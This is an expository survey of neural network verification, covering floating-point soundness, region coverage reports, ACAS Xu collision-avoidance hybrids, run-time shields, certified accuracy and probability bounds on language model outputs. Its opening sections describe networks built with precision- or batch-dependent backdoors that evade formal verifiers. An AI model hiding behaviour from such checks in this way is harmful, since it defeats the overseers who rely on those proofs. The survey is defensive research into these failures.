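In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited these differences. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ leaves it unchanged, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. They built neurons that use such sums to detect the precision or the order of additions, then inserted them into a network that classifies handwritten digits. One resulting network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor,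 classified 0.11% correctly when it received the images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten detected the batch-dependent backdoor, but none detected the one that depends on precision or the one that only a few unusual orders of addition would trigger. None of the eight environments they tried activated this last backdoor, but they argue that a sound verifier must cover it because such an order is possible.

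They also proved that ordinary interval bounds do cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the network. This requires a system that always calculates in the same known order, and parallel hardware often does not.

These networks are malicious by design, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. The paper studies a fast certifier that computes an upper limit on how quickly the winning label can lose its lead as the input changes. The certifier declares an image robust if the lead is too large to disappear within the permitted distance. The limit is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the extra margin also absorbs rounding errors.

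On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found that a formally verified certifier issued false certificates, but only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual distances for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and adjusted the next layer to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit arithmetic loses the small differences between the labels when the numbers are this large. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. At least 24 of these certificates were false, as were at least 7.9% of the certificates for a similarly altered classifier of small colour photographs.

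Rounding probably changes a coverage fraction very little when the network comes from a trusted source, although inputs at the edges of a verified region may still fail. If the source is untrusted, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be badly misleading.

Several tools account for rounding, but some certify far fewer inputs as a result. Murray's certifier subtracts a proven limit on the rounding error from the lead. In 64-bit arithmetic, this removed no certificates. In 32-bit arithmetic, the loss was small on five of the six main test networks, but on the colour photographs the certified share fell by 27.2 percentage points. In 16-bit arithmetic, the certifier could not certify any images. The same network can therefore have a high coverage fraction at one precision and zero at another.

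Another option is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no answer in the rest. CBMC solved the most programs correctly, 371, but raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 and made no errors. These tools are not yet practical for producing a region report for a large network.

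Counterexamples need to be checked as carefully as proofs. When Manino and colleagues translated 208 violated properties from VNN-COMP into C, they could not reproduce the failure for two of them. Running every counterexample on the deployed program takes almost no time and shows whether the failure occurs there.

Many popular verifiers do not claim to account for rounding errors. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT among those that assume exact arithmetic, and *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes VERAPAK as "not floating point sound". Users of such tools can at least require a safety margin. In the example, proving that the output is at least 0.001 instead of 0 would lower the largest possible verified share from 87.5% to 87.45%. But the margin guarantees the result only if someone has also proved that rounding errors stay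 below 0.001. Murray's altered networks show that a guess at this bound could be badly wrong.

### Coverage, purity, number of regions and time

A tool that accepts regions without a full proof also needs to report how much of their volume is safe. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* defines the error of a list of regions as the fraction of their combined volume that is unsafe. Purity is the safe fraction, or one minus the error. The table gives purity and preimage coverage for several descriptions of the safe part of the example square.

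| Regions reported as safe | Number | Preimage coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole square | 1 | 100% | 87.5% |
| The left half | 1 | 57.1% | 100% |
| The left half and the lower right quarter | 2 | 85.7% | 100% |
| The left half, and the right half up to x2 = 0.75 | 2 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| The verified boxes after six rounds | 34 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Polytopes from PREMAP | 3 | 100% | 100% |

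Two boxes can give perfect purity or much better coverage, but not both. Adding boxes improves coverage without reducing purity, and slanted regions do the same with fewer pieces.

The fourth row also shows why total volume is a poor check on a list of regions. The two boxes have a combined area of 87.5%, exactly the true safe share, but they include a failing triangle and leave out a safe one of the same size. A developer who compared only the totals would mistake the list for a perfect one.

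RF-ProVe also saves time by accepting a few failing inputs in the regions it reports. The right compromise between purity, coverage and time depends on how those regions will be used. If a system will treat every input in them as safe without a further check, a small loss of purity can cause accidents, while a loss of coverage only makes the system more cautious than necessary. If a developer only wants an overview of a network's weaknesses, a few slightly impure boxes may be more useful than a thousand pure ones.

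### A model report for the example network

A reader can interpret a coverage fraction only if the report also states the choices behind it. The format below draws on the problems and remedies discussed above and is not an established standard. It describes the example after three rounds of splitting and then an attack on each box that the bounds left undecided.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | f(x1, x2) = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), final version |
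| Property | f ≥ 0 for every input in the domain |
| Verdict | Violated |
| Domain | x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, fixed before verification |
| Weighting | All inputs equally likely, since no data from real use exist |
| Verified | 84.375%, in 6 boxes |
| Wholly violating | 9.375%, in 3 boxes, apart from single corner points where f = 0 |
| Falsified, may be partly safe | 6.25%, in 4 boxes |
| Undecided | 0% |
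| Limits on the safe share | 84.4% to 90.6% |
| Limits if high values are more common (density 4·x1·x2) | 59.2% to 72.8% |
| Smallest box | Sides of 0.125 |
| Type of guarantee | Proof for every point, from interval bounds; exact volumes |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers; the proofs do not cover rounding |
| Known counterexamples | (1, 1) with f = −0.5; (0.6, 0.98), (0.73, 0.85), (0.85, 0.73) and (0.98, 0.6) with f = −0.08 |

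The verdict comes before the percentages so that nobody mistakes 84% for a pass. The report lists falsified boxes separately, with one counterexample for each, because they count towards neither limit. Readers can judge from the size of the smallest box whether further splitting could still help, and here it could, since each further round would halve the gap between the limits. The second weighting shows how much the result depends on an unchecked assumption. The boxes belong in an attached file, because readers need to know where the regions are to act on the percentages.

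A report based on sampling would also need to state the number of samples per box, the share of each box that is allowed to fail, and whether the stated confidence applies to each box or to the whole list. If the tool only estimated the volumes, the report should give a confidence interval for them.

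## Acting on a map of verified regions

The most direct way to use a region report is to let a network act only where a proof covers it and rely on a fallback elsewhere. Engineers have worked this out in detail for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system whose developers wanted to replace its large lookup table with 45 small networks.

### Keeping part of the lookup table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues proposed pairing the networks with a small extract of the table. They treat the table as the specification, so a network is correct wherever its advice matches the table's. In their view, the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote are too weak a basis for certification because nothing links them to the official standard for such systems.

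The design works as follows:

1. The grid values of the table divide the space of encounters into boxes.
2. For each box, a verifier computes every piece of advice that the network can give there.
3. If the table gives each of these pieces of advice at one or more corners of the box, the network handles the box.
4. Otherwise, the box goes on a list of exceptions, together with its table entries.
5. In flight, a check module looks up the current encounter. If it lies in a listed box, the system uses the table entries, and if not, it uses the network.

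DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, processed the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete verifiers then spent 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network design, on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided.

The full table needs about 4 GB, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that one version of the hybrid agreed with the table 95.4% of the time even without the fallback. They put its networks at about 122 MB and the extract of the table at only 162 kB.

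The figure for the networks is probably far too high, because the 45 original networks have the same layers and together need less than 3 MB. The hybrid would fit on the flight computer with either figure.

The proofs cover only a small part of the domain. Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second and assumed that both fly at the same altitude, which left 304,000 boxes. Letting all five inputs vary would give about 36.8 billion boxes. At the same pace, the computation would take more than 600 years instead of 48 hours, although newer verifiers are much faster and can check many boxes in parallel. Damour and colleagues expect slower aircraft to receive similar advice in most cases but did not prove it.

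Agreement with the table is also a loose requirement in some boxes. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice at every corner, so the network must give that advice throughout the box. In the rest, the network may give any corner's advice anywhere in the box. For example, if the table advises "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may advise "strong left" very close to the "strong right" corner.

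### Exact agreement on a grid

Christensen and colleagues rebuilt the hybrid for HCAS and VCAS, which give horizontal and vertical advice. Julian and Kochenderfer published both as simplified, open-source versions of the real systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). Christensen and colleagues ran each network on every point of the table's grid, instead of proving anything about boxes, and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong.

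| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

For VCAS, the networks fail on only 2.2% of the points, but the exceptions take up 99.4% of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB.

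They compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that the full ACAS X needs, which makes the savings look larger than they are. According to Julian and Kochenderfer, the tables for HCAS and VCAS take up only 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, and they store a score for every possible piece of advice, while the hybrid returns only the best one. A plain table that stores only the best advice, in one byte per grid point, would need about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the hybrid in both cases. Only the estimated compact version for VCAS would be smaller. The hybrid may still save memory for the full ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues expect to need about 1.2 billion grid points per network.

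The guarantee covers only the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point, and the HCAS grid has just 41 values for each angle, about one every 9 degrees. Damour and colleagues' boxes also cover the space between grid points.

### Why safe answers can add up to an unsafe flight

A verified region covers only one evaluation of the network, but a flight involves a long series of evaluations. Suppose the inputs of the example network describe a machine's state, and x1 rises by 0.1 every second. At (0.45, 0.9), the machine is in the verified left half of the square, and the output is 0.15. After one second the output is 0.05, and after two seconds it is −0.05, which violates the property.

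A series of answers can also be dangerous even if each one is acceptable on its own. If another aircraft is straight ahead, a strong left turn and a strong right turn may each avoid it, but a system that switches between the two every second keeps the aircraft flying almost straight toward it.

To rule this out, a proof has to include how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer do this in four steps:

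1. They divide the space of encounters into small cells and use the verifier ReluVal to find all the advice that the network can give in each cell.
2. They start with every cell in which an encounter can begin.
3. From each of these cells, they compute all the cells that the aircraft could reach one second later under any of the possible advice.
4. They repeat this until the set of reachable cells stops changing or includes a near collision, which means less than 500 feet of horizontal and 100 feet of vertical separation.

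If the set stops changing and contains no near collision, the system is safe for all future time under the assumed motion. The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, so a near collision in the set doesn't prove that the real system is unsafe.

| System | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Vertical acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the expected value | Safe |
| VCAS | Vertical acceleration within 6 ft/s² of the expected value | Not proved |
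| VCAS | Pilot reacts up to three seconds late | Not proved |
| VCAS | Same delay, but the system may reverse its advice only once | Safe |
| HCAS | Exact turn rates and a slightly slower intruder | Safe, at least 1,046 feet apart |
| HCAS | Both aircraft equally fast | Not proved |

Individually sensible advice can fail when the pilot responds late. When the intruder is slightly higher, the system advises a descent. If the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb, the aircraft rises past the intruder, and the system now advises a climb. By the time the pilot starts to descend, the advice is wrong again. Preventing a second reversal solved the problem without changing the networks.

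The proofs needed many small queries. ReluVal answered 52.5 million for VCAS in about five and a half hours of processor time, and 14.8 billion for HCAS in 227 hours.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the original 45 networks without fixing the speed of either aircraft. They rounded the state of the two aircraft so that the networks could receive only a limited number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether an encounter could have led to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system.

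The method usually found near collisions in less than a minute, and the near collisions also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so two regions that look far apart in a report can be physically adjacent.

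Random testing finds few of these cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained an average of 17 near collisions. When the altitude difference changed during the encounter, most batches of that size contained none.

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounding is safe against every intruder in the range if one's own aircraft flies at a constant speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system. For an operator, the range from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second is a more useful verified region than thousands of boxes for single answers, because it covers the whole encounter.

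The hybrid design partly avoids the problem. If it always gave the table's advice, every flight would unfold as it would with the table, so the hybrid would be only as safe as the table. The table is a compromise between reducing collision risk and avoiding unnecessary alerts. Neither version of the hybrid guarantees flights identical to the table's, because Damour and colleagues allow some deviation inside mixed boxes and Christensen and colleagues round the inputs.

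### Checking regions while the system runs

Looking up a region is fast. On a desktop processor, Christensen and colleagues measured an average of 20 microseconds per answer for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, including the time to run the network. The system updates its advice once per second.

Whether the list stores exceptions or verified regions matters more. Damour and colleagues store the exceptions, which saves memory when there are few of them, but the system then uses the network for every input not on the list. If a bug drops a box from the list, the system will use the network there without a proof. A check that stores the verified regions uses the fallback for every input outside them, so the same bug would only make the system use the fallback more often. In the example, such a check would accept an input if x1 + x2 is at most 1.5 and x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1.

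Both checks test the sensor reading, which may differ from the true state. Suppose the system uses the example network only in the left half of the square, and readings of x1 can be wrong by up to 0.05. A true value of 0.54 can then appear as 0.49 and pass. To keep the true state in the left half, the check must accept only readings up to 0.45. Engineers should apply this margin to the outer border of the verified area. If they applied it to every side of a box with sides of 0.125, only 4% of its area would remain.

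The margin keeps the true state inside the region, but the network still calculates its answer from the wrong reading. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore include sensor errors in the proof by enlarging each cell by the largest possible error before computing the advice the network can give there. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, this took about a hundred times as long, and they could not prove HCAS safe. In many enlarged cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so it might keep switching between them.

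No fixed margin helps if a sensor fails completely. If the sensor freezes at (0.2, 0.2), its reading will pass the check every time, wherever the machine really is. The system needs another way to detect the failure, such as a second sensor.

A run-time check can also test the next state before the controller acts. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* uses a second network, V, as a certificate. The certified states are those where V is at most 0. A verifier has to prove that every certified state is safe and that a simple backup controller always leads from one certified state to another. At run time, a shield calculates the state that the main controller's action would lead to. If V is at most 0 there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

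If the car starts in a certified state and moves exactly as the model predicts, it stays safe forever. The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that drives around obstacles. In five simulated runs, the main controller alone collided every time, the backup alone collided four times, and the shielded car never collided. The shield intervened 58% of the time on average. The team also drove a real car around six obstacles without a collision.

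These tests don't confirm the proof's assumptions. If those assumptions had held and the runs had started in certified states, the car could not have collided under the backup controller. The verified model treats the free space on each side of the car as constant, although it changes as the car passes obstacles. The proof also doesn't cover the steering delay added in the simulation or the car's braking whenever its predicted state was not certified. By Wilks's rule, five runs without a collision exclude only collision rates above 45% at 95% confidence.

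### Retraining where the network fails

Developers can also use the failing regions to improve the network. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* for agents that learn by trial and error. These agents normally start each training episode from a state chosen uniformly at random. ε-retrain collects the parts of the state space where the agent broke a behavioural preference, called "retrain areas", and starts some episodes there. A factor ε, which shrinks over time, controls the switching between the two kinds of start.

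Marzari and colleagues tested the method with hundreds of random seeds on walking, power network and navigation tasks. They report significantly better performance and faster learning, and they use formal verification to measure how far the agents respect the preferences. The training method guarantees steady improvement on average, but this doesn't ensure that any particular region becomes safe.

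The work on safety certificates tests more directly whether regions are more useful for training than single counterexamples. Its baseline attacks the certificate V to find individual failing states, trains V on them and calls an exact verifier when the attack finds no more. The new method instead uses decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to enclose likely failing regions in boxes. It draws states from these boxes, keeps only those that fail and trains V on them. It recomputes the boxes at regular intervals and calls the same verifier at the end.

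The table gives averages over three random seeds. Coverage, which the team estimated by simulation, is the share of truly safe starting states that the certificate includes.

| Task | Coverage, attack | Coverage, regions | Time, attack | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Vehicle avoiding an obstacle | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Model race car | None | 61.6% | Timeout | 1,729 s |
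| Pole on a cart | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

Using regions reduced the average time on every task and clearly increased coverage on two. On the cart-pole task, coverage was slightly lower, although the abstract reports larger certified regions on all benchmarks. The team attributes the lower coverage to the curved boundary of the failing area, which boxes fit poorly.

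The exact time savings are uncertain. For the robot arm, the standard deviation of the baseline's times was 10,340 seconds, more than their average. Three runs could not vary that much if they had all stopped within the stated limit of 150 minutes, so the limit evidently did not apply to every full run.

Another comparison suggests that the regions themselves help. With them, the proof of the robot arm's certificate succeeded after about 2,100 training steps. When the team replaced the regions with states chosen uniformly at random and left the rest of the method unchanged, the certificate was still unproved after 5,000 steps.

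### Why the old map no longer applies

Retraining changes the network's weights, and every bound in a region proof depends on them. Suppose a developer retrains the example network to remove the failure at (1, 1) and obtains 0.5 − ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.2). The output at (1, 1) is now 0.5, and the violation rate has fallen from 12.5% to 4.5%. But the new network fails wherever x2 − x1 exceeds 0.7, for instance at (0, 1). These inputs all lie in the left half of the square, which the old report correctly listed as verified.

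Corsi and colleagues found that violation rates can change greatly during training. Over the last 60 updates of an agent that moves across a grid, the rate fell by more than half in one cell and rose elevenfold in another, although ordinary tests showed little difference between the agent's versions.

A developer can still save some work by starting the new proof from the old boxes, since many may pass again without further splitting. If the old proof left a margin, a bound on how much the output has changed may be enough to show that a region is still safe. For example, the original output is 0.5 everywhere in the lower left quarter of the square, so any retrained version whose output differs by at most 0.5 there is also safe. The developer has to prove this bound for the whole region, because testing a few inputs could miss the largest change.

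Enumeration-guided training uses the regions only as guidance. After training, the verifier checks the final certificate over the whole domain, so the guarantee doesn't rely on old maps.

### Fairness in each part of the domain

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) applies region reports to decisions about people. It checks individual fairness, which requires a network to treat two similar people alike whatever their race, sex or age. Fairify divides the inputs into parts and returns a proof or a counterexample for each part that it can settle. Biswas and Rajan evaluated it on 25 real-world networks from four sources.

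The tool simplifies the network separately for each part to make each query easier. A ReLU that is provably off throughout a part contributes nothing there, so a verifier can ignore it. In the lower left quarter of the example square, ignoring such ReLUs leaves only the constant 0.5.

Because the fairness property compares two people, separate proofs for each part of the input space do not cover pairs whose members fall in different parts. If the two people differ only in the protected attribute, never splitting that attribute's range avoids this problem. If they may also differ slightly in other ways, some pairs will still fall in different parts.

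Suppose the example network decides on loans and approves an application when its output is at least 0. Let x1 be 0 for one group of applicants and 1 for another, and let x2 be the applicant's debt. Everyone in the first group gets a loan, but members of the second get one only if x2 is at most 0.5. If we cut the domain at x2 = 0.5, the network treats both groups alike in the lower part and approves only applicants from the first group in the upper part.

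A lender could use the network only for debts up to 0.5 and have a person decide the other cases. This rule treats two applicants with the same debt alike. But if one group has higher debts on average than another, more of its members will wait for a manual decision. A proof of individual fairness in each part doesn't show how the whole procedure affects the two groups.

### What aviation guidance asks for

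Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrid with a concept paper on machine learning published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA asks for evidence that a network behaves stably across its entire operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which it is meant to work, including rare ones. Objective LM-04 requires measurable limits on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs. Objectives LM-10 and IMP-11 require developers to verify the trained network and its final implementation against their requirements.

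Under these objectives, a proof for 97% of the domain can be evidence for that part, but the applicant still has to deal with the rest. The applicant could, for example, add a fallback, or narrow the domain if the aircraft enforces the new limits and the mission doesn't need the excluded conditions. According to a review that Christensen and colleagues cite, formal verification, run-time monitoring and restrictions on a system's design each meet only some certification objectives.

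Christensen and colleagues argue that their hybrid meets all three objectives by design, because they have checked every grid point and corrected every error. This is the developers' own assessment, not a regulator's decision. It also assumes that the grid is the domain, which leaves open whether rounding a real encounter to the nearest grid point is safe.

Few other uses of machine learning have such a clear reference for the right answer. A network that detects objects in camera images, for example, has no complete table to match. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes part of a development process for such a system, based on ARP6983, a planned industry standard for machine learning in aviation. Developers first specify the operational design domain, then derive the requirements for the data and the network. This order makes it harder for them to shrink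 the domain unnoticed after a failure.

A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE (United States) is preparing the standard. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* uses the group's drafts to build a structured safety argument for ACAS Xu. In such an argument, each claim is supported by stated evidence, so a proof about one region can support a claim about that region while other evidence covers the rest.

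The rules were still changing in August 2026. Christensen and colleagues worked with Issue 02 of the EASA paper, while a proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was open for consultation. They described the industry standard as forthcoming, but its publication alone will not settle what counts as sufficient proof. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* explains that developers can use compliance with a standard to certify a system once the authorities have recognised the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

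## Images and language models

The most detailed region reports describe networks with a few measured inputs, such as distances and speeds. An image classifier takes thousands of pixel values, and a language model takes text of almost any length. Researchers can prove properties of both, but only for small neighbourhoods of single images or responses to particular prompts, not for large parts of the input space.

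### Certified accuracy

The usual coverage figure for image classifiers is certified accuracy, the share of images in a labelled test set that a verifier certifies. To certify an image, the verifier must prove that the network gives the correct label to that image and to every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each colour value.

Ladner and colleagues give current figures for the six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN left about 5% of queries unanswered. The figures cover 10,000 test images per network. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

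| Test images | Largest change | Network | Correct without changes | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Limits on the robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
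| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, since the verifier might have proved some or all of those images robust with more time. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the first two rows, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust, because the two networks' ranges from certified accuracy to the last column overlap.

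Certified accuracy is a share of test cases, not of the space of possible images. Because images have so many dimensions, the first network's 6,604 verified neighbourhoods together fill less than 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of that space. The small fraction matters little in itself, because almost all of the space is random noise that no camera produces.

If the test images resemble the photographs that the system will receive, the first network's certified accuracy on new photographs should be within about one percentage point of 66%. If the camera or the weather changes, that figure may no longer apply. A single average can also hide large differences, so developers should report certified accuracy separately for each class and for conditions such as night and rain.

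A verifier can also examine a new photograph while the system runs. It may prove that every image within 2/255 of it gets the same label, though it can't tell whether that label is correct. If an attacker has altered the photograph by no more than that, the original is one of those images, so the attack didn't change the label. The tests above allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, which is too long for a vehicle.

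The competition's scores do not measure certified accuracy, because its organisers want difficult queries. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses a 100-class version of the data set, the proposers removed images that a basic method could verify. For the vision transformer benchmark, they also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

### Boxes of pixels and boxes with a meaning

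PREMAP can divide the neighbourhood of a handwritten digit into verified polytopes, but few people could use the result. The RF-ProVe paper, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, excludes images from its experiments for this reason. It describes regions as "interpretable and actionable" in structured tasks such as aircraft control, and says that image data sets lack such semantics and are less meaningful for safety analysis. For example, an engineer can act on a region described by "speed below 200 feet per second", but not on one described by "pixel 312 darker than 0.4".

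They add that PREMAP and ε-ProVe already struggle with the task of steering towards a lead aircraft, so images would make the comparison harder without adding insight. This second reason may become outdated if the tools improve, but the first would remain even if verification were instant.

One way to avoid this problem is to describe images by what they show. In a benchmark from the competition, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The benchmark combines an image generator and this controller into one network with only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A box in this input space is a range of positions and headings, which an engineer can understand. Another benchmark does the same for images of a vehicle ahead, with five inputs and networks of up to 68 million parameters (the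 weights and constants set in training).

A region report for such a network would cover only the images the generator can produce, so if the generator can't produce images of a wet taxiway, the proofs don't apply to those images.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, starts from real camera movements. A detailed 3D scan shows the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every image within those ranges. The movements have a clear meaning but are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

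### How large a network verifiers can handle

The networks in the 2026 competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 each, and the classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have between 2.5 and 3.8 million. The largest network is VGG16, an image classifier. Its 18 queries cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Tools can't necessarily answer every query about a network in the competition.

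The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. Changing one pixel of the input may leave most of a huge network's ReLUs in a fixed state, while a larger input change can leave many of a small network's ReLUs uncertain. Architecture matters too, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The competition's vision transformers therefore have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The proposers also reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one.

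Memory is another limit, because a verifier that uses linear bounds must normally fit the network's weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one graphics processor (GPU). Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both between two GPUs. For a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, this reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. In deeper networks, however, the method had to use interval arithmetic for some layers. The bounds of a six-layer digit classifier remained sound but changed by more than 700, which makes them useless in practice.

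Their second method splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. It gives the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But it saved no memory in full branch and bound on the digit classifier, whose weights take up 1.5 MB. The adjustable ReLU slopes for all the subproblems took up about 1.5 GB, and neither method splits those. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two GPUs and say the next step is to split the slopes.

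Bound propagation is therefore far from being able to handle modern language models. Some of those discussed below have 70 billion parameters, nearly a million times as many as the competition's largest vision transformer.

### Keeping the geometry for text

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and no sentence lies halfway between two others.

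The competition's safeNLP benchmark gives sentences a geometry by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent them. Its proposers wrote variations of each sentence, such as paraphrases and versions with typing errors, computed a 30-number embedding for each variation, and drew the smallest box around these embeddings. A verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the correct answer everywhere in the box. The benchmark has two classifiers. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions.

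Such a proof covers the small classifier but not the language model that computes the embeddings. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, and the only way to tell is to compute its embedding. A run-time check could do this and send any question outside the box to a fallback, much like the region checks for controllers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, the mechanism in a transformer that determines how much each part of the text influences another. For example, it proves that the same few words receive the most attention throughout a bounded neighbourhood of one input. This supports an explanation of how the model works, but it doesn't show that the model's answer is correct.

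### Bounding the probability of a bad response

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can lead to many responses, so there is some probability that a response has a given property. This probability can replace the safe share of a region.

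Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute guaranteed limits on it for a single prompt. Their tool, also called BEAVER, works as follows:

1. It starts with an empty response, whose probability is 100%.
2. It selects the most probable response that it hasn't yet settled.
3. If this response is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and adds each continuation to its list.
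4. If it is complete, a fixed program called an oracle decides whether it violates the property.
5. BEAVER repeats steps 2 to 4 until every unsettled response is less likely than a chosen tolerance, or its budget runs out.

Suppose a model answers a prompt with a plain "No" 60% of the time and starts with "Sure" 30% of the time. BEAVER finds that the "No" is harmless, and that a fifth of the responses starting with "Sure" are harmless and the rest harmful. Harmless responses account for 66% of the probability, harmful ones for 24%, and unexplored ones for 10%, so the true probability of a harmless response is between 66% and 76%. These are the limits V and 1 − W from the region reports, with responses in place of boxes.

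Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no tool of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. BEAVER drops very unlikely tokens to save memory but counts their probability as undecided, so the limits remain valid.

They tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a bad response. They call a prompt "risky" if they can prove that the property holds with a probability below 90%, "safe" if they can prove that the probability is at least 90%, and "open" if they can prove neither. The table shows the results for 300 prompts per task.

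| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The smallest model did best on toxic text, and the largest did worst on code. Each prompt took about two minutes. BEAVER uses only the model's output probabilities, without analyzing its layers, so it can compute sound limits for models far too large for bound propagation.

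A prompt can count as "safe" here even if the response is toxic up to 10% of the time, so a user who sends it ten times could have a 65% chance of at least one toxic response. Responses for these two tasks had at most 32 tokens, so BEAVER counts a response as harmless even if it would have turned toxic at the 33rd. The number of likely responses grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the main challenge.

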